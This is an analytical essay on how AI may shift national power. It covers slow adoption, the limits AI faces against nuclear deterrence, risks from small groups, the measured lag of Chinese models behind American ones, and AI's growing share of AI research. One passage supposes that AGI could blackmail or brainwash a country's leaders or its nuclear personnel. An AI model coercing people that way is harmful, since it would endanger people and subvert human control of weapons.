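Factories took decades to make good use of electricity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882. According to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and their share took about two more decades to reach half.

Electric motors were slow to improve factories because the factories had to be reorganized around them. In older factories, a single steam engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to each machine. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings, new equipment and managers who understood the new layout.

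Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI may be at the stage of the single large motor. By their rough estimate in early 2026, the United States had more than five million AI chips, which could write several times as much text in a day as all the books in history contain. That output had not yet changed the foundations of national power. But they also allow that the models may not have been capable enough, in which case a new generation might suddenly make many new uses possible.

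In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies build it into products, individuals start to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage can be slow. According to Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor point to AI tools for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which often fail in real hospitals. Self-driving cars have taken far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformation of most fields to take decades.

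Companies can now release a model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but many of them may hardly use it. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models that reason at length before answering to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors said they used AI, but only about 12 percent asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

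The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves report that use of thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. OpenAI removed an obstacle to adoption with a product update, without users having to learn anything, and obstacles of this kind can disappear in a day.

Laws and institutions change more slowly. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. Even successful adoption may bring no advantage when rivals do the same. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write longer arguments, the court has more to read and neither side is better off.

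Militaries have their own reasons for adopting AI slowly. Commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose behavior they cannot predict or explain, and militaries have to buy it through procedures designed for ships and aircraft. Pruet and colleagues note that much of the debate over when far more capable AI will arrive is now about whether it will take two years or ten, and that both are short compared with the time security institutions take to change.

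### Five races and a marathon

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, and Jim Mitre of RAND apply this reasoning to American policy. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, a summary of their 2025 article in *Foreign Affairs*, count five races between the United States and China:

- to build the most capable AI
- to bring AI into military and intelligence agencies
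- to bring AI into the economy while managing the disruption
- to supply the chips, data centres and technical standards that other countries use
- a "race to the bottom", in which both countries cut corners on safety

They think the United States might be narrowly ahead in the first race but is much weaker in the others. American security agencies lack early access to the newest models, buy technology slowly and resist changing how they work. China leads the world in installing industrial robots, and its government requires civilian industry and the military to share technology. As frontier models become easier to obtain, being first to build them may matter less than using them well.

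RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) calls the AI competition a "diffusion marathon" and proposes a national strategy for spreading AI. It criticises the belief, common among American security officials, that the first country to build AGI will win within a few years. Chinese leaders may already see the competition similarly. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a congressional committee that China's leaders want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI.

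A country can also fall behind in a long competition by adopting AI carelessly. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND paper, Jackson (2026) measures success by the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. By this measure, a country that gains 10 units and loses 4 is behind one that gains 8 and loses 1.

This is good advice if AI brings gradual gains. But if the first country to build AGI could disable its rivals' forces within months, a rival with better-trained workers and safer hospitals would have no time to benefit from them. The marathon strategy therefore depends on the forecast of gradual gains and is not evidence for it.

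### If AI can do the whole job

The best reply to the gradual view is that an AI able to do a worker's whole job might not require people to reorganise around it, unlike electricity and machine tools. A company could treat it like a new employee who reads the manuals, joins meetings, uses the existing software and asks a colleague when stuck. Aschenbrenner made this argument in *Situational Awareness*, calling such a system a "drop-in remote worker". Companies might take so long to integrate weaker models that the drop-in worker would arrive before they finish, and its economic value would then come as a jump.

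As in AI research, the parts of a job that people still do at their old pace limit how much faster the whole job can go. An AI that did the whole job would remove that limit, so slow gains today could still be followed by a sudden gain. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, makes the related argument that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, it does not follow that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies.

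Such an AI could also speed up its own adoption by rewriting old software, training staff and preparing the documents that regulators or procurement offices require. Much of the delay in adopting a technology comes from this kind of office work.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, respond with evidence from software development, a field with few regulatory barriers. They describe the work as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI compresses the execution layer, but they think better models alone will not remove the other two. For instance, a customer still has to decide what it wants, and someone has to answer for the result. They conclude that the evidence is already sufficient to reject the idea that AI will cause massive layoffs once it crosses some threshold of ability.

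This is good evidence about the coding agents available by June 2026, but much weaker evidence about an AI that could also do the deciding and delivering, because programmers were still doing those parts of the job.

Physical limits are harder to get around. An AI might plan a campaign in minutes, but the army would still need shells, fuel and vehicles. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) argues that even after AI met an agreed standard for AGI, industries would need many complementary innovations before AI made them much more productive. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same limits would hold back an AI that improved itself, since it could not remove outside obstacles by redesigning its own software. They acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

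Institutional limits are partly a matter of choice. Narayanan and Kapoor think many of them should exist, and call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. A government that feared losing a war could waive its procurement rules and shorten safety trials, and a criminal gang would ignore such rules. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore strongest for the peacetime economy, where hospitals, banks and airlines have good reasons to be careful.

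### Where change could still be fast

Gradual gains can add up to a large shift in power, as they did for the United States before 1914. They can also shock a rival. Horowitz notes that by the mid-nineteenth century every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but that Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them to move its forces quickly. After years of preparation, Prussia went to war with Austria in 1866 and won in seven weeks. Other armies then reorganised in similar ways, so the advantage did not last.

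Fields that consist entirely of software can change much faster. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in February 2026 that coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision) "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison 2026). His account is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's findings a few months later, since programmers' daily work changed within about two months but their jobs survived.

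Hacking, code-breaking and the analysis of intercepted messages have a lot in common with programming. Small teams can do much of the work on computers, and an intelligence agency can try out a new method without building a factory or asking the public. A state might make large gains in these fields within months, even if its economy took decades to adapt. This is consistent with the gradual view, as long as such gains are not enough to decide a conflict between major powers.

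## The case that nuclear weapons limit states while small groups gain most

Fast gains in hacking or code-breaking would matter less between major powers if neither could use them to conquer the other. James Fearon thinks nuclear weapons already prevent such conquest and will continue to. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", a chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even a state with AGI could not safely invade a country able to destroy some of its cities. He uses "AGI" loosely to mean anything from today's models to superintelligence. He worries more about small groups, because nuclear threats do little to restrain them.

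### Why a weak nuclear state is hard to coerce

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A state gets it by making some of its weapons too hard to find or destroy. The United States has missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, as well as bombers. Russia and China drive some of their missiles around on large trucks. An attacker who misses a few of these weapons may lose several cities.

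Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, argues that the most important change was not greater explosive power but that a state could now destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. His main example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a determined great power. Now its arsenal protects it, and the United States, despite having thousands more warheads, has not been able to make it stop building weapons. Fearon concludes that an economy made much larger by AI would not help an invader either.

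North Korea is a less clear-cut example than it looks. Nobody had invaded it in the half-century before its first nuclear test in 2006. It had an alliance with China, and Fearon notes that its conventional missiles can hit Seoul.

Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the states bid by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose two states would each lose 1,000 units of value in a nuclear war, and they are fighting over a province worth 10 units to the first and 50 to the second. The first should accept at most a 1 percent risk of nuclear war, and the second up to 5 percent. The second can outbid the first even with a much weaker army. War remains possible, and Fearon thinks it becomes more likely the more both sides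 care, as they might over Taiwan or Kashmir.

To escape this situation, a state with AGI would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets.

### Destroying every weapon at once

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined this problem for each type of weapon in a March 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. AI could combine readings from sonar, magnetic detectors and radar satellites to detect a submarine that human analysts would miss. But radar hardly penetrates seawater, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Each can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous for an attacker.

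Missile trucks look like an easier target. The United States probably has more satellite images than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at finding patterns in them. But the defender can hang netting over roads, build decoys and drive the trucks faster, none of which requires advanced AI.

Even a very good attacker would probably miss something. Suppose a state has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a failure rate of no more than about 1 in 20,000 per launcher.

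In practice, many failures would share a cause. For example, a decoy that fools the targeting software once may fool it everywhere. Each launcher in the table has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, and only the correlation between failures varies.

| Cause of failures | Chance that no launcher survives | Chance that all 200 survive |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 13% | Practically zero |
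| Half independent, half shared | 36% | 0.5% |
| All shared | 99% | 1% |

Two launchers survive on average in every row. Dependence makes complete success more likely, but it also creates a real chance that the whole arsenal survives and fires back.

The attacker would not know which row applied, or whether 99 percent was the right figure. If the true figure were 98 percent and failures were independent, the chance of complete success would be under 2 percent. At 99.9 percent, the chance would be 82 percent. Fearon thinks that even AGI could not estimate these odds reliably, because the attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. This is a good argument when the arsenal is large but a weaker one when it is small, since an attacker with a 99 percent chance against each of 20 launchers would destroy them all 82 percent of the time.

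*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game theory paper, gives a formula for when a first strike is worthwhile. The attacker wins a prize worth V with probability π, suffers damage D if the strike fails, and loses I either way. It breaks even when V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If I is zero, the prize must be worth more than six times the damage when the chance of success is 13 percent, but only about 1 percent of the damage when the chance is 99 percent. The paper then assumes that the first state with AGI would dominate its rivals so completely that they could not retaliate, an assumption that Fearon's chapter rejects.

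The formula also treats every failure as equally bad, but strategists disagree about whether that is right. According to 80,000 Hours, most academics think a strike that destroyed 90 percent of Russia's weapons would be pointless, because the rest could still devastate the United States. But American policy has long been to limit the damage where possible, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Better AI cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how much damage a leader would accept. Fearon doubts that many leaders would gamble on a strike outside a crisis, but he worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

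An attacker might instead try to block the order to retaliate. Fearon proposes cutting nuclear command systems off from outside networks and protecting any remaining radio messages with strong encryption and random code tables printed on paper. He expects any disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a response automatically.

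Winter-Levy still considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems, and the hardest to assess. An attacker could not safely test its software on the real network, because the defender might mistake the test for the start of a war.

### Problems that more computing may not solve

The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further than Fearon in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). As Fearon summarises it, Geist argues from theoretical computer science that no AGI could combine sensor data well enough to guarantee a disarming strike, because the data would be incomplete and the problem so complex that even a quantum computer might not solve it.

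Such problems grow quickly, as a simplified example shows. Suppose three sensors each detect the same ten identical-looking trucks, and a computer must work out which dot from each sensor belongs to which truck. There are about 13 trillion possible combinations, and with 20 trucks there are about 6 × 10³⁶. Software can take shortcuts, but these often find a good answer without proving it is the best. A good answer is enough for most military purposes, but perhaps not for a strike that must destroy every target.

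Better sensors could make the problem much easier, for instance by picking up small differences between the trucks' engines. Winter-Levy also thinks a disarming strike would be extremely hard, but he told 80,000 Hours that he was not sure he would go as far as Geist.

Missing information is harder to get around. If a crew chooses its next hiding place by tossing a coin, no computer, however powerful, can predict the choice. AI could also help the side that is hiding. In a review of Geist's book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, Karadeniz (2025) highlights the idea of "fog-of-war machines", meaning AI that helps a military deceive its enemy.

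### Stopping the missiles that are left

Fearon thinks a near-perfect missile defence would be even harder to build than a disarming strike. Interceptors would have to hit warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, all within half an hour. The attacker could add cheap decoys or use missiles that change course at random. Winter-Levy says an American system could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and thinks it might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

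Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that steers itself over long distances, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon also suggests that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. But using hidden bombs for deterrence would be dangerous, because someone might steal one or their discovery might start a war.

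Fearon mostly treats the disarming strike and the missile shield as separate problems, but a state could combine them, and then neither would have to be perfect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a truly effective missile defence would let a state strike first even if some enemy weapons survived. If a strike destroyed 95 percent of 1,000 warheads and the defence stopped 90 percent of the rest, five would get through. That could still kill millions of people, but a ruthless leader might see five warheads as very different from 1,000.

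### If an AI lead made weapons cheap

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that high costs have protected deterrence more than physical limits have. If a missile costs $1 million and its interceptor costs $10 million, a state that relies on missile defence will run out of money first. By the mid-2030s, a large lead in AI could cut the leading state's military costs about tenfold by automating engineering and paperwork. That state could then afford satellites that look for submarine wakes, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this could reduce first-strike deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders more willing to order a strike.

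The cost estimates do not fully support this. In Pimpale's example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only bring it down to $1 million, the same as a missile. At the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, 31 to 51 percent of spending goes on making and delivering the product, so eliminating all research and office costs would make the companies only two to three times cheaper to run. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to reduce production costs by about 70 to 80 percent. That may be possible, because those costs include engineers' time, and military equipment carries extra costs for paperwork and security. A much richer state might also be able to win if interceptors cost as much as missiles. But interceptors in orbit would not stop a torpedo or a bomb already hidden in a port.

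A rival would also see thousands of satellites going up and have time to respond. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a sudden improvement in how a state analyses the intelligence it already collects would be harder to notice. The defender might not know that it needed to move its launchers differently. Winter-Levy thinks the crucial question is whether AI creates new advantages faster than threatened states can adapt. Such a lag has some precedent. For parts of the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because the Soviet Union was slow to make them quieter. Its tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike.

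Generous and colleagues think that constant innovation could probably always preserve the United States' ability to retaliate, but warn that it might lead to a destabilising arms race. Some countermeasures are also dangerous, such as letting junior officers launch nuclear weapons, which a state might do if it feared losing its leaders. Horowitz (2026) expects states that are less confident in their second-strike forces to be more likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that using AI in military decisions could raise the risk of nuclear war, for instance if an adversary manipulated the AI. So even if states can still retaliate, AI could make deterrence more likely to fail by accident.

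### Groups that deterrence does not reach

A nuclear state can already destroy another country's cities, so AI adds little to the worst damage that state could do. A small group that cannot make such a weapon today has much more to gain. Fearon expects AI to give more people the means to make biological, chemical and perhaps radiological weapons. He also expects more laboratory accidents.

States have reasons not to use such weapons. Their enemies can retaliate, treaties restrain them to some extent, and a disease might spread to their own people. A terrorist group may have no territory to threaten, and its members may be willing to die. If a government is secretly behind the group, the victim may not know whom to punish.

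Fearon argues that if anyone could make and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. If one person in 100 million tried, that would be 80 people. Even if the authorities had a 99 percent chance of stopping each of them, independently, there would be a 55 percent chance that at least one succeeded. The authorities would have to be nearly perfect, which is as hard for them as it is for the attacker in a nuclear first strike.

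Fearon notes that producing and spreading a dangerous agent on a large scale is difficult, and easier to detect than making a small amount, which may be why such attacks are rare. A pathogen that spread from person to person would remove much of this obstacle. AI might also help scientists design vaccines and treatments, so deaths would not necessarily rise as much as the number of capable attackers. Fearon presents this part of the argument as a guess, and it depends on how much AI adds to what small groups can already do.

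The other danger is what Fearon calls mass subversion. AI could help small groups run better propaganda campaigns that make people distrust their government and one another. He thinks it fanciful that AI could get a huge majority to believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects more division instead. Governments would then find it harder to get people to act together, including on the dangers of AI. But Fearon says social media already has this effect, and states can run such campaigns too, so mass subversion is weaker evidence than biological weapons that small groups would gain the most.

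Small groups might also gain much more ability to do harm than power to get what they want. A cult that released a pathogen could kill many people without making anyone obey it. A group that threatened to release one might extort money or concessions, but it would have to prove that it had the pathogen without revealing where it was.

### Domination without invasion

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the rest are more exposed. Fearon accepts that AI could help an attacker take land from them, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AI would help defenders more, because attacking troops have to cross open ground, where defenders could target them with better sensors and weapons. Countries such as Germany and Japan rely on an American promise to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. In the auction, that promise has a weakness, because the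 United States may accept less risk for an ally's territory than for its own.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy also doubts that a state could dominate a nuclear power without invading it. He says the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic strength but still cannot make it give way on the issues it cares about most. He thinks sanctions, hacking and propaganda have a poor record against nuclear states in general.

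This is good evidence that wealth alone cannot force a nuclear state to give up something vital. It is less useful for judging slower domination. A leading state might come to control the chips, software and satellites its rivals depend on without ever making a demand worth risking nuclear war over. North Korea has kept its government but has little influence over the rest of the world, and great powers would want much more than that.

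Covert methods are even harder to deter, because the victim may not notice them in time. Fearon considers whether AGI could blackmail or brainwash a country's leaders or the people who run its nuclear forces. He says he does not know what anyone could do about it, but he suspects there would then be bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

### Can anyone put limits on a superintelligence?

Some analysts doubt that arguments about today's submarines and computers reveal much about what a superintelligence could do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh's view that a superintelligence would have powers people have traditionally attributed to gods. They compare people asking whether it could disarm a nuclear state to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

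Fearon calls this way of arguing "AGI Calvinball", after a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. For any proposed defence, someone can imagine an AI that defeats it. If AI could do anything that physics allows, nothing could protect against it, and the only rational policy would be to destroy AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. Fearon thinks it is more useful to ask what a superintelligence could not do.

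Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They are right that Fearon's reply does not make a godlike AI any less likely. But Fearon is still right about policy, since a government cannot decide how many submarines to build on the assumption that any defence might fail.

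Some of Fearon's limits would constrain a superintelligence more than others. It could not predict a coin toss without the necessary information, or be sure of finding a truck that no sensor had detected. But it might build much more reliable missiles and run much better simulations, in which case an attacker's equipment failures and lack of real tests would protect a nuclear state less than they do today.

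## Whether a lead in AI grows or disappears

Since 2023, American companies have built every model to top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, which compiles the index, calculated that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to 14 months in data that run to December 2025. A seven-month lead might grow into the equivalent of years if the leader can use AI to speed up its own research, but it may never last long enough to be useful if followers can quickly copy whatever works.

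### How far ahead the United States is

Published estimates of America's AI lead over China range from almost nothing to about a year. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the gap in model performance had "effectively closed", and Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* gives the American lead in March 2026 as 2.7 percent. The Index measures the gap in Arena scores, according to Fortune (2026). These scores come from people voting for whichever of two models' answers they prefer.

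Arena scores work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two scores matters. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the percentage gap without changing any votes. For a leader with about 1,500 points, a 2.7 percent gap is about 40 points, which means voters prefer its answer roughly 56 percent of the time. Voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini about as often, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), though mini models do quite a bit worse on some other benchmarks. So two models can be nearly tied in votes and still differ significantly on harder work.

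CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, used a different method in April 2026 to assess DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. It ran nine benchmarks in five fields and estimated an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task. A gap of 400 points between two models multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek's. GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent of tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time. On tasks that DeepSeek solves 95 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve 99.6 percent, so the two would look almost equal.

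DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by 3 points on a mathematics contest (97 percent to 100) but by 34 points on a programming test that CAISI keeps private (44 to 78).

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish implied a lag of only two months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar discrepancy. Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers can train their models towards a public test, even without meaning to, so the private results are probably more accurate.

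The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap while CAISI found a widening one. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, so it could not drop those on which DeepSeek did well. It could still have chosen fields in which American companies do well.

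How Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares with the best American models depends heavily on the test. When it came out in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared models on 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

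Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that earlier open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a six-month lag in overall ability for one of the same models, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several more estimates. The table compares the estimates given in months.

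| Source | Date | Models compared with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Open-weight, overall | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | December 2025 | Chinese, overall, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight, overall | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
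| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. Of the two trackers that repeated their own measurements, AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk, but Epoch AI found that the overall lag had grown by a month.

The percentage gaps in news reports swing much more. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026 (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026), and in October the state-run China Daily reported a new low of about 3 percent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cited scores of 65 and 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and suggested that the lag could grow to nine months.

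The apparent gap between American and Chinese models depends partly on when they are compared. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the leaders jump ahead, and the followers then work out how and catch up. The two countries will therefore look about even just after a Chinese release, but the American lead will look large just after an American one.

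These comparisons also leave out models that companies have not released. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question in mathematics, that one of its internal models had found. The American lead is therefore probably longer than the lead measured from released models, unless Chinese companies hold back their best models for as long.

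### How followers keep up with less

Chinese companies have stayed only about seven months behind the frontier on average, with far less compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI's newsletter *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that poorer companies are unlikely to make up for a tenfold shortage by inventing better methods faster, because richer companies can afford more experiments and higher salaries. This leaves copying as the remaining way for poorer companies to keep up.

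Ideas are fairly easy to copy. Once a rival knows that something works, it can focus its effort there. A small team of academics came close to reproducing the protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies built similar models within months.

Even a company that learned a new method on the day a rival released its model would need perhaps three months to train its own model with it, and the rival would keep making progress in the meantime. Leaders can also learn from followers by reading their papers and inspecting their open-weight models.

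Copying a model's outputs probably helps more. In this practice, loosely called distillation, the follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing this. About four billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to pass on much of a model's reasoning ability, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower get several times more out of its compute, which narrows a tenfold gap but doesn't close it.

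Small copies of an AI model lose much of its ability. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions. A copy with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent, where guessing would score about 25 percent. A follower also needs its own large-scale training by trial and error to make a model reason well across many kinds of task, and it cannot query a model that the owner keeps private.

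Commentators disagree about how much of China's recent progress comes from copied outputs. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, argues that they explain at most a small part of the strength of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and credits the company's own work on data, algorithms and training. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why the model did so badly at hacking. Both could be right if Moonshot copied little overall but relied on copying in the fields where it was weakest.

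Stealing the model itself would be a much bigger shortcut. A trained model's weights, or parameters, are a large file. A trillion of them stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online about a week after Meta started sharing them with approved researchers. Thieves can also take know-how. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing hundreds of files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working for Chinese firms.

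Stealing the leader's model would close the gap at first. But if the leader kept improving at the same pace, a thief who could not build on the stolen model would be six months behind again after six months. The thief would also need enough chips to run the model. Theft would matter most if the stolen model could do AI research itself, which is the case that worries Aschenbrenner.

### Why falling prices do not close the gap

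The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is falling about 13-fold a year, according to a September 2026 estimate by David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI. At that rate, a task that costs $1 million today will cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

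Falling AI prices greatly help anyone who wants to do what the leaders could do last year. A ministry with $100,000 can soon afford work that only a large company could once pay for. But the leader pays the lower prices too, and buys more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. If each dollar also goes 13 times further, the company can do 52 times as much. A rival with a flat budget can do only 13 times as much, so it falls behind despite the lower prices.

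*The Price of Progress* (2025) found the same pattern in the cost of testing. The price of reaching any fixed level of performance had dropped steeply, but running benchmarks on the newest models cost as much as before or more, because those models were larger and did more reasoning.

Falling prices can produce a steady lag between a leader and a follower. Suppose the follower always has a tenth of the leader's budget. It can match the leader's work once the price has fallen tenfold, which takes about 11 months when the price falls 13-fold a year. If copying cuts the follower's disadvantage to threefold, the wait is about five months. The lag stays the same as long as both budgets grow equally fast.

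Five months is close to the measured lags, but the match may be partly luck. The 13-fold figure is for the cost of using models, and the cost of training them probably falls more slowly. If training became only three times more efficient each year, the rate Aschenbrenner used for AI software, a threefold disadvantage would mean a lag of a year.

The lag in this calculation depends on relative budgets, which may be diverging. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may actually be widening. *Keeping up with the GPTs* says the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and China's trouble making enough advanced chips, but is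 less sure about the longer run.

### How much of AI research AI already does

A lead could also grow without any change in budgets if the leader's models did a growing share of its research. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

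OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The company hopes to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026).

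These figures do not mean that research is going that much faster. Even if AI did its 26 percent of the work instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. Long projects also require many tasks in sequence. An agent that succeeds 46 percent of the time would complete three tasks in a row only about 10 percent of the time, if the outcomes were independent. Someone has to find and fix its failures, which takes up part of the time saved.

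*Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, which is consistent with a modest effect. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were producing over three days' worth of research output for every day its human researchers worked. But this measures the amount of work done, and a company could triple that amount and still wait just as long for its experiments to finish.

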